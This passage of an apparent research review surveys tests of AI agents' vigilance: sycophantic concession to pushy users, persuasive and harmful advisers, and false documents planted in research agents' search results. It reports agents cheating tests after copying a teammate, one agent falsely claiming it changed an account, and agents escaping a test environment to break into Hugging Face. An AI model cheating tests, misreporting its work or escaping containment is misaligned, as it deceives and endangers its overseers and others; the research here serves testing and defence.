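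The two sets also contained different questions. GPT-6 Luna consistently got only 148 of 1,777 questions wrong, and these were presumably hard ones. The benchmark's answers to some of them may be wrong, in which case an agent that rightly rejected the "correction" would count as stubborn. Comparisons of one model under different kinds of pressure are more reliable than absolute values, because the questions stay the same. The scripted user also never answered the clarifying questions that agents asked in 17% of conversations, though asking one is often the best response to an unexplained objection.

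### Repetition, citations and stronger wording

GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded more readily when users kept repeating their answer than when they plainly disagreed, but it was no worse at telling who was right. With repetition, it conceded to 21% of wrong users instead of 3%, and to 83% of right users instead of 40%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, hardly changed (1.63 to 1.72), while c, which measures its reluctance to concede, fell from 1.08 to −0.07. A conventional test would count only the concessions to wrong users, so repetition would appear to make the model seven times easier to mislead.

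Citations did more damage. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five of the seven models more willing to concede and reduced d′ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. The agents couldn't look up the cited textbooks, which were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. An agent that recognised the titles should therefore have found it easier to tell which users were right. The study didn't test what happens when a mistaken user cites a real book.

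Basta and colleagues hold that a citation the agent can't check should carry no weight, because anyone can make one up. That seems too strict for ordinary users. People who can name a textbook may well be right more often than people who can't, and if so, a somewhat lower threshold for accepting their corrections would be reasonable. The fall in d′, the measure of how well the agent tells correction from manipulation, is harder to defend.

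Stronger wording generally did not make the models more likely to concede. Four people rated how much pressure each message applied. Each extra point raised the odds of a concession by about 30% for Ministral 14B, the only model to concede more as the rating rose, and cut them roughly in half for the GPT-6 models. When pressure continued over several turns, a concession was most likely at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, kind of pressure and question set. A tester with a limited budget would therefore learn more from extra questions than from a longer series of escalating threats.

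At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent whether the user's message had changed its answer. After conceding to a wrong user who had cited nothing, five models denied that the message had changed their answer in 1–9% of cases, Ministral 14B in 16% and Ministral 8B in 31%. These figures are less reliable than the others because three people who classified a sample of the explanations often disagreed, and because the question was ambiguous. It referred to "my previous message", but the message just before it had asked the agent to restate its answer. Llama took the question to be about that request in 44% of its explanations after giving up a correct answer. Quoting the intended message would avoid this ambiguity.

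### From answers to actions

An agent that gives up a correct answer might also break a rule when a user insists. Basta and colleagues tested this with a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. The user applied similar pressure whether or not they had passed. The agent concedes wrongly if it changes the address without verification, and refuses wrongly if it turns away a verified customer.

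Five of the seven models made no unauthorised changes in 960 conversations each, and they served at least 98% of verified users. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes mainly when the user claimed authority, and it did so in 36% of those conversations. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified users, and in 20% of verified cases it told the user it had made the change but had not called the tool to make it. A test based only on the agent's messages would have counted these false reports as successes.

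Giving way on answers didn't predict breaking the policy. The difference may come from what the agent could check, more than from whether it was answering or acting. In the support task, a line from the system settled who was right, and the agent had instructions to trust that line. On the benchmark questions, it had only its own reasoning. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give the question-answering agent a reliable reference to consult, or make the support agent decide from conflicting records. Zero failures in 960 independent trials would put the true failure rate below about 0.3%, but all 30 support scenarios came from one template, so the trials were too alike to support such a precise claim.

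### Persuasion over several turns

A user who wants to mislead an agent will usually give reasons. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models with false but persuasive messages that GPT-4o wrote. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medicine and whether a social media post was hateful. The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion over four turns. Some versions added politeness, statistics or a claim of authority, and others told the model it had low self-esteem.

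After each turn, the researchers asked the model the original question separately and left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect the next turn. The separate check is worth copying because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer when asked the question again.

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust model, resisting in 84% of cases on general knowledge but only 43% on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B resisted in less than 5% of cases in every subject, and when it gave in, it did so at the first attempt 82.5% of the time. Size was again a poor predictor of robustness, since Qwen 2.5 7B resisted in 49% of cases on average and the 72B version in 33%.

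No tactic worked best on every model. On general knowledge, polite wording made Llama 3.2 3B more resistant, raising its score from 4% to 24%, and claimed authority raised Mistral 7B's score from 9% to 27%. Asking models to state their confidence with their answers lowered robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, so a tester who wants confidence ratings should collect them in a separate copy of the conversation.

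Huang and colleagues argued only for wrong answers, so their scores can't show whether the robust models would also have resisted a sound argument. Their definition also counts answers that were wrong from the start as robust, since a model can only fail by abandoning a correct answer. They tested mostly small or older models, so a tester should reuse their procedure but not rely on their percentages. To calculate d′, the tester could add equally well-written arguments for the correct answer on questions the model gets wrong.

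### Advice with a known accuracy

None of these tests can show how far an agent's belief should have moved, because the agent isn't told how reliable the user is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told a model how reliable its adviser was. The model first chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. It was then told that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same answer or the other one. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could vary its accuracy and its answer freely.

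Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, it reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule warrants. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 37% and make it switch. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. Even when the opposing adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance with two options, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

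When the same model could see its first answer, opposing advice changed that answer in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. This effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern. A merely sycophantic model should also give too much weight to supporting advice, and it shouldn't resist more when its own answer is visible. They found similar biases in GPT-4o and other models, though all of these models are now old and the task required only short answers. The result suggests that a long-running agent's openness to correction could depend on whether the harness presents an earlier conclusion as the agent's own. A tester should try the same correction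 with and without that attribution.

One of their side experiments used a method that could also let a tester use the same questions for right and wrong users. They asked the model which of two numbers was even and secretly replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time. However, a planted error is probably easier to spot than one the agent made itself.

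### Whether rewards for pleasing users cause sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers reward models for pleasing people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

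*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people rating answers for Anthropic were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy these preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, because that evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training algorithm.

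Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which allows a more direct test. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three such model families on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the preceding stage, in which the model imitates example conversations. However, many of those examples came from stronger models that had already been through preference training, so people's liking for agreement may have influenced the models indirectly.

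Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerged at the preference stage. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, and the rest depended on training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. As the title indicates, the training examples could be neutral, so even here sycophancy need not come from raters rewarding flattery.

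Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating how models respond to a claim placed next to the question from how they respond when the user objects to their answer. They tested 13 versions of open models, from raw to fully trained. Even the raw models gave weight to the claim, and gave more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Dropping an answer when the user objected came mostly from later training. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models usually kept their answers, and every fully trained model dropped its answer more often than they did.

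On one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, raw models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers during a conversation. The objections in that test escalated to include justifications and citations, and a second model judged the replies. Yao and colleagues instead used a bare objection and read the model's answer from a single letter. Both studies used mainly small models. Rewards for pleasing users probably contribute to sycophancy under some training recipes, but they are not the only cause, and knowing that a particular agent went through RLHF is not enough to predict how it will behave.

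Rewarding agreement should by itself change c, making a model readier to concede to everyone. The results suggest that d′, the ability to tell correction from manipulation, also falls. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the assistants that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. If a user offers no reasons, an agent's own certainty is one of the few clues to who is right, and these models made little use of it. Qwen 2.5 Instruct, however, gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, so training an assistant doesn't have to destroy this ability.

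### Questions that take a claim for granted

A user can also pass on a false claim without disagreeing with anything. The purchasing manager might ask, "Now that the second line is open, how soon could they deliver?" Linguists use the term accommodation for a listener's silent acceptance of what a sentence takes for granted. Accommodation is usually sensible, since conversation would stall if people disputed every assumption. But an agent that replies with a date has accepted that the line is open, and a test that counts concessions will miss this.

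ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, includes 3,777 statements with built-in assumptions and records whether a model's reply accepts or challenges them. Yang and colleagues found that models already accepted these assumptions at a high rate after pretraining, and that later training changed this little for most models. Emotional validation of the user, by contrast, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Models may learn to accept assumptions from ordinary text, where writers rarely dispute the assumptions in what they have just written. If so, removing rewards for flattery would do little to change this behavior.

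The benchmark doesn't record which assumptions are true, so a model with a high acceptance rate may have been right to accept many of them. A tester can fix this by asking each question twice, once with a true premise and once with a false one, and using the two acceptance rates as H and F. For the manager's question, one version would show the agent a company filing with the second line in operation, and the other would show it a filing in which the line never opened.

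## Testing how an agent treats advice from interested parties

A sales representative for one of the pump firms probably knows better than almost anyone whether its second line is running. She also earns more if the purchasing manager's agent believes it is. Psychologists call discounting a claim according to what the speaker stands to gain from it "motivational vigilance". An agent that ignored the representative would lose a good source, so the test is whether it discounts her claims by the right amount.

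### How much a rational listener would discount

Wu and colleagues took their standard from a model of rational advice-taking by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, in which the listener works backwards from a recommendation to the reasons for making it. The speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward, R_L, and her own, R_S:

R_joint = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). She tends to say whatever will lead the listener to an action with a high joint reward. The listener knows this and considers how likely she would have been to say the same thing if the product were bad.

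Suppose someone recommends a pump firm and knows whether it is a good choice, worth +1 to the manager, or a bad one, worth −1. The two are equally likely beforehand. A commission, if there is one, is worth +1 to the speaker. If she recommends the firm with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3R_joint)) and otherwise stays silent, the agent's belief that the firm is a good choice should become:

| Who recommends the firm | No commission | Commission |
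|---|---|---|
| Colleague (λ = 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The commission matters less when it goes to the colleague, because she would rarely recommend a bad firm even for money. A paid stranger would recommend nearly any firm, so the stranger's advice is almost worthless. An agent therefore has to consider a speaker's incentive and benevolence together, and a rule such as "distrust anyone who is paid" would be too crude.

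### Stated incentives and real advertising

Wu and colleagues tested ten language models on scenarios of this kind. In one, a romantic partner, friend, neighbour or stranger recommends a credit card and will earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. Each language model rated the card for all 16 combinations of speaker and bonus. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to the speaker. The researchers fed these separate ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the card. The comparison shows whether a language model's judgments are consistent with each other, but not whether it trusts strangers the right amount.

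GPT-4o's opinions correlated at 0.91 with the rational model and at 0.94 with those of people in the same scenarios. The other large models without built-in reasoning came close. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the scenario made it the person receiving the advice, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, which is the usual position of an agent. All of these models are now old.

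The fit nearly disappeared when the researchers turned to 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. They asked three models to rate each product, the value of the deal to the channel and the channel's concern for its viewers. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model never exceeded 0.19. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. Even with that instruction, the fit was generally worse for long messages. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the messages and zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues conclude that other details distract models from the speaker's motives.

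Some of the drop in correlation may come from the change of test. In the credit card scenario, only the speaker and the bonus vary, and the language model is shown every combination in one conversation. Every YouTube channel in the sample was paid, the messages rarely disclose how much, and the products differ. A sensible listener's ratings would depend on the product, which the rational model doesn't account for, so a low correlation doesn't show that the advertising persuaded the language models. Wu and colleagues also had no human ratings of these messages for comparison. A tester could get a clearer answer by showing an agent the same advertisement with and without a disclosed payment and measuring how much the disclosure lowers its rating.

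### An adviser who helps or harms

An agent could rate advertisements sensibly and still follow bad advice in the middle of a task. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave an adviser to agents built on six recent models and measured how often the agents succeeded. In Web Navigation, the agent looks for a safe download of a video game by following links between pages copied from real websites, and some of the pages carry viruses. In Online Commerce, it chooses the best of four listings for the same kind of item, and at least one listing is a real scam. In Code Merging, it chooses which of four proposed changes to a program fixes a security flaw. The other three either add new flaws or only appear to fix the original one.

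The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of advice before each decision. A helpful adviser argued for the best option, while a harmful adviser argued against it or for a bad option.

| | Number of tasks | No adviser | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online Commerce | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
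| Code Merging | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Without an adviser, the six models' average scores ranged only from 67.2% to 74.4%. Harmful advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With these average effects, the agents would gain from listening to advisers only if more than about two-thirds of them were helpful.

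Twenty-four tasks are too few to rank the models. The largest fall in the study, Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 75% to zero in Web Navigation, amounts to three tasks.

Robinson and colleagues also report that skill at a task did not predict resistance to harmful advice. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the correlation between the two was 0.28 (p = 0.25). With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The positive correlation depends entirely on one pair, Gemini 3.6 Flash in Web Navigation. Without it, the correlation is about −0.15.

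Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) did find that newer models resisted misleading advice better. In one test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a capable agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports. Robinson's agents had only one adviser and couldn't make such comparisons, which may be why skill helped them less.

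### Judging advice and acting on it

In the adviser study, Robinson and colleagues separately asked the same models to rate the action the adviser wanted, from −1 if it worked completely against the goal to +1 if it was the best possible step. Harmful actions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54, and all six models rated the helpful actions higher. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust the adviser too naively to use that ability when they act. They therefore built a "vigilance harness" in which the agent's own rating helps decide whether it follows the advice.

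To find out whether a model rated an action as bad and then took it, a tester should compare the rating with the choice on each task. The averages don't show this. If every rating had been either −1 or +1, an average of −0.47 would mean that 26% of harmful actions got the top rating. Some averages were also close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8's average for harmful actions was −0.17, and in Web Navigation the models' average for helpful actions was 0.05.

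A more serious problem is that the rating prompt Robinson and colleagues publish gives the model the proposed action without the adviser's argument for it. A model that can solve most of the tasks alone should rate actions well under those conditions, but reading an argument can change its judgement. One harmful message praised a suspiciously cheap 1969 Camaro as "rust-free, long-owned" and half the price of the others, and an agent that read it may have come to think the car was a bargain. In that case, the agent misjudged the car and acted on what it believed.

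A tester could tell these explanations apart by asking the agent to rate the action in a copy of the conversation that includes the adviser's message. If the agent still rates the action below zero but takes it, Robinson and colleagues are right. If the rating rises, the adviser has persuaded the agent.

The rating question could also prompt scrutiny that the agent would not otherwise have given the advice. Agents had to judge directly whether a step was a mistake, whereas in the task they had to reply with their choice and no explanation. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. When they asked six models to review statistical claims one at a time, the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Robinson's models were more discriminating, since they rated helpful actions higher, but they may have formed a judgement only because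 they were asked for one.

The adviser's introduction may have mattered too. The prompt presented its message as an "advisor recommendation" from "another player", which suggests help, and mentioned no motive to mislead. Trusting such an adviser is often reasonable. But because the agents were told of no such motive, the study tested whether they could see through bad arguments more than whether they allowed for the speaker's interests. When the researchers added a warning that the recommendation might be manipulative, agents with a harmful adviser recovered 18 points on average, so a trusting default explains part of the fall. In Code Merging, though, the warning gained them less than one point. Perhaps the agents could not tell that the argument there was wrong, even when they had reason to doubt it.

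### Other evidence of a gap

Researchers have found similar gaps in tasks without an adviser. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "judgment-action gap" for the difference between what a model calls right as an observer and what it does as the agent. In the 48 scenarios of *DelegationBench* (2026), models either judged a proposed action or carried out the task themselves. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the models in the adviser study, chose to ask the user first in 40% of its judgements but in only 6.7% of the tasks it carried out.

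Pradhan and Goley's main experiment is closer to the work of a research agent. Four colleagues in a message thread gave conflicting estimates of, for example, how many customers a company keeps, and the model had to settle on one figure. One colleague disagreed with the rest and supported her estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the thread, impossible statistics still increased the estimate's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did.

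In the customer example, the models' written reasoning suggests that they usually didn't assess the statistic at all, and that they often didn't act on their doubts when they had them. The five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the statistic in only 12–29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, called an interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst "significant weight".

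Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the second fault in three open models. The models had to choose between tools when a stated policy ruled one out. As the models chose, the researchers could still read from their internal activity whether a tool broke the policy. Altering this activity to push the models' explicit verdict strongly towards "block" shifted their preference between tools by less than 4% as much as altering the choice directly did. The models were breaking a rule rather than taking advice, so the result shows only that a model can hold a correct judgement that has little effect on its actions.

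If an agent never evaluates advice while it works, its developer may only need to ask it to. If it evaluates the advice but ignores the result, the harness has to make its actions depend on the evaluation. Anthropic's models understood that sources have incentives but didn't act on this without prompting. Anthropic describes this as a missing disposition, which fits either fault.

### Copying a teammate

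An agent can also influence another without advising it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

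Those agents all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so this result depended on the problem.

The study is good evidence that agents influence each other's conduct, but an agent can copy conduct without adopting a belief. The cheat did pass the test, and the record correctly showed that a program had accepted it, so an agent could copy it without believing anything false, even while knowing that the rules forbade it. Vaid suggests that the record may have supplied a working method, or that the "accepted" label may have acted as permission. If it acted as permission, the agents would have adopted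 a belief about what the team tolerates. The label clearly mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had overturned the decision, but copying remained common even though the agents had just read that the cheat's author was penalised.

The teammate's example also influenced agents more than its recommendation did. When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, about the same as the 54 that cheated without the message. An honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. The effect carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the first agents had learned that cheating was allowed, most apparently didn't pass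 that on in their notes.

In a July 2026 incident, by contrast, one agent seems to have taken a false belief from another. Robinson and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. It would have discovered its mistake if it had checked who sent the message and whether that sender could authorise anything.

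To tell whether an agent believes its teammates' claim or is only copying them, a tester can again check whether it works out a consequence of the claim that no teammate has. For example, if the teammates give a figure for a pump firm's output and the agent uses it to recalculate the delivery date, it has probably accepted the figure as true. If it only repeats the figure, it may be copying them.

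## Testing what a research agent does with a false document

A false web page can mislead an agent even if no adviser recommends it and no teammate has acted on it. This matters most for deep research agents, which search the web, read what they find and write a sourced report with little supervision. They often rely on pages that anyone can edit. The simplest tests give a model one document that contradicts something it learned in training. Harder tests put a false document among an agent's search results and check whether the document's conclusion appears in the finished report.

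### When a document contradicts what a model learned

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models kept to what they had learned in 47% of conflicts, but in 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in an existing passage, whereas Xie's team used fluently written arguments for the wrong answer.

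In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one in which they had sometimes altered the answer. GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong, and 90% of the time when only the document was right. If we treat these figures as F and H, GPT-4o's d′ is about 1.0 and its c is −0.8, a strong bias towards following the document. Claude Opus followed correct documents just as often but wrong ones only 31% of the time, for a d′ of about 1.8.

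The models were less likely to follow a document if they were confident in their own answer or if the document's answer was far from it. GPT-4o accepted a document that raised the maximum dose of a drug from 30 mg to 45 mg, but not one that gave 300 mg. This is sensible, but it lets modest errors through. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found the same weakness in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health that contradicted facts the models reliably got right. The models flagged a problem in nearly all the least plausible documents but in only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which people are also least likely to catch.

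Whether following a false document is a mistake depends on what the model could have known. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models on news events from before and after their training cutoff, giving them either a true or a false passage. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time on the older events and 92% of the time on the newer ones. On the newer events, it also answered correctly 87% of the time when given a true passage. It had little knowledge to help it tell the true passages from the false ones, and it could not search. Believing a plausible news report is reasonable in that position, so a test of vigilance must either use a fact the model knows or give it a way to check.

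The wording of the prompt also matters. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, its rate of false answers on older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. Further comparisons on newer events suggest that giving the passage priority caused the harm and that asking for a check partly offset it. A tester who asks an agent to verify a document should avoid telling it in the same instruction which source to prefer.

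Many false documents were once true. The retrieval systems in *HoH* (2025) returned outdated information more than half the time, and this information damaged answers far more than irrelevant passages did. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had been reversed. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right on its own. Giving models the dates of the document and the question helped only a little. Once the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. An agent can't tell from a page's age whether anything has replaced the page, so it has to know that already or look it up.

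### One false document in a long research task

A research agent can search for other evidence, which should make a false document easier to reject. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with a framework called MisKnow-Agent. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that call for long reports, and paired each with a specific false conclusion, which they checked against authoritative sources. One was about a nonexistent chemistry-software feature that 92% of research groups had supposedly adopted. A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, with varied publishers and styles. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

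The researchers put these documents into the search results of two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They ran each framework with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, but had to supply the documents as local files because they couldn't alter its search results. The documents made false claims but gave the agents no instructions, so the test measures whether agents believe what they read rather than whether they obey it.

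The main measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate, the percentage of completed reports in which the agent endorses the false conclusion as its own. A report doesn't count if it only mentions the conclusion, refutes it or calls the evidence uncertain. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports, and its verdicts matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

| | Open frameworks (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
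|---|---|---|
| No false document | 0% | – |
| One false document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Up to three (the default) | 61.0% | 54% |
| Up to five | 58.3% | 50–56% |
| High-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

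The zero in the first row shows that the documents caused the adoptions, though it is unsurprising, because no agent would invent such specific claims by chance. In the open frameworks, one false document was enough to produce nearly the full adoption rate. Position in the search results hardly mattered, with a rate of 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Gemini's rate, by contrast, doubled between one document and three. Gemini may also have had more reason to trust the documents, since people who give an agent a file usually want it to use the file.

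The effect of style is harder to interpret because the styles differed in length. The researchers asked for papers of 1,200–2,000 words, blogs of 700–1,100, news articles of 450–800 and posts of 120–300. Adoption fell in the same order, so the agents may have responded to the amount of supporting detail rather than to the look of a paper. The comparison of publishers is easier to interpret because the researchers told the model to change the publisher and web address but keep the writing equally good.

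DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 67% of reports and WebThinker in 55%. The gap was statistically significant only with Intern-S1-Pro, where it was 21 points, mainly because WebThinker retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and DeerFlow in 94%. Once they had retrieved one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates, 76% for WebThinker and 81% for DeerFlow, so the gap doesn't mean that WebThinker judged evidence better.

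MisKnow-Agent also has no matching set of true documents, so it measures F but not H. A fairer test would add true documents that are equally surprising, with the same publishers and styles, and count how many of their conclusions reach the agent's report.

### Why late documents do more damage

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false documents appeared. The adoption rate was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search results and 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. It rose to 85.5% when they appeared at the end of the last search results, just before the agent wrote its report.

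The agents had finished their ordinary searching by then, so they were unlikely to find anything that contradicted the new claim. A careful agent would have searched again or labelled the claim as unconfirmed. But an agent shouldn't reject a document only because it arrives late. If a pump firm publishes a filing an hour before the purchasing manager's report is due, for example, the agent should use it.

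The agents may have adopted false claims from early documents less often because later reading showed the claims were wrong, or because the claims dropped out of their notes. WebThinker, which compresses what it reads, adopted early false claims in 28% of reports, compared with 53% for DeerFlow. When the documents arrived just before writing, the rates were 88% for WebThinker and 83% for DeerFlow. This pattern would fit WebThinker forgetting much of what it reads early on, in which case it would lose true findings too. Inserting true documents at the same three points would show whether it was correcting early claims or forgetting them.

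### How a false claim reaches the report

Research agents repeat a cycle of planning, searching and summarising until they write the report. A false claim can pass through every step of this cycle without the agent checking whether it is true.

An agent's plan affects what it accepts as an answer. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent lists "find each firm's current output" as a step. The false market report gives a single figure that completes the step, while a true answer may require combining delivery records with a company filing. After accepting the figure, the agent may base its next search on it, such as by searching for when the second line will reach full capacity. The results may never address whether the line opened.

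Researchers have measured this kind of spread in very different ways. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) could trace only 0.2–1.8% of five research agents' planned actions to an earlier unsupported claim. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports that when one step of a task failed, the next failed 91–100% of the time. But accuracy fell steeply along those tasks anyway, so many of the later steps might have failed without the earlier error. Neither figure measures how likely an accepted false claim is to mislead the next step.

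At the reading stage, an agent may stop searching too soon if it finds a direct answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with questions about invented business records, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record contained the answer, so the agent had to combine several. The researchers then added one short document that named the wrong supplier. The accuracy of four capable models fell from 82–96% to 1–26%. GPT-5.4's average number of searches per task fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. *IRB* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering, where models reasoned less once they had retrieved text to rely on.

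Compression can then remove the record of a claim's source, and claims can also become attached to the wrong source. Zhan and colleagues found that for 7–21% of the claims in their reports and summaries, six agents cited a document that didn't support the claim, although they had retrieved another that did. This differs from inventing a reference because both documents exist. The researchers chose questions that tended to produce errors, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

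The agent may write the report from its notes rather than from the original pages. A precise figure is easier to build a conclusion on than a set of partial records, and adding a citation makes it look checked. Zhu and colleagues inspected WebThinker's runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and found that WebThinker had stored false evidence from early searches and reused it during writing. Luo and colleagues found that models were less clear about which statements came from a document when the document was more formal. The manager could then mistake the market report's claim for the agent's own finding.

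*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate record of each finding, with an exact quotation, the web address and the search that produced it. The record is stored without further rewriting by a model. With such records, the manager's agent could see that its delivery date depends on one page, but not whether that page is right.

### Recognising a false document and using it anyway

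Zhu and colleagues argue that agents adopt conclusions from documents that models can recognise as false. Before the test, five models with web search had all classified every document as misleading. The five included all three models that ran in the open frameworks, but not Gemini.

The unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers kept only documents that all five verifiers rejected. If any verifier judged a document to be real, they revised it and tried again. They also report no verdicts on a comparable set of true documents, so a model that called everything misleading would have passed. The researchers prompted the verifiers to reject any claim they could find no support for, which would lead them to reject some obscure true claims as well.

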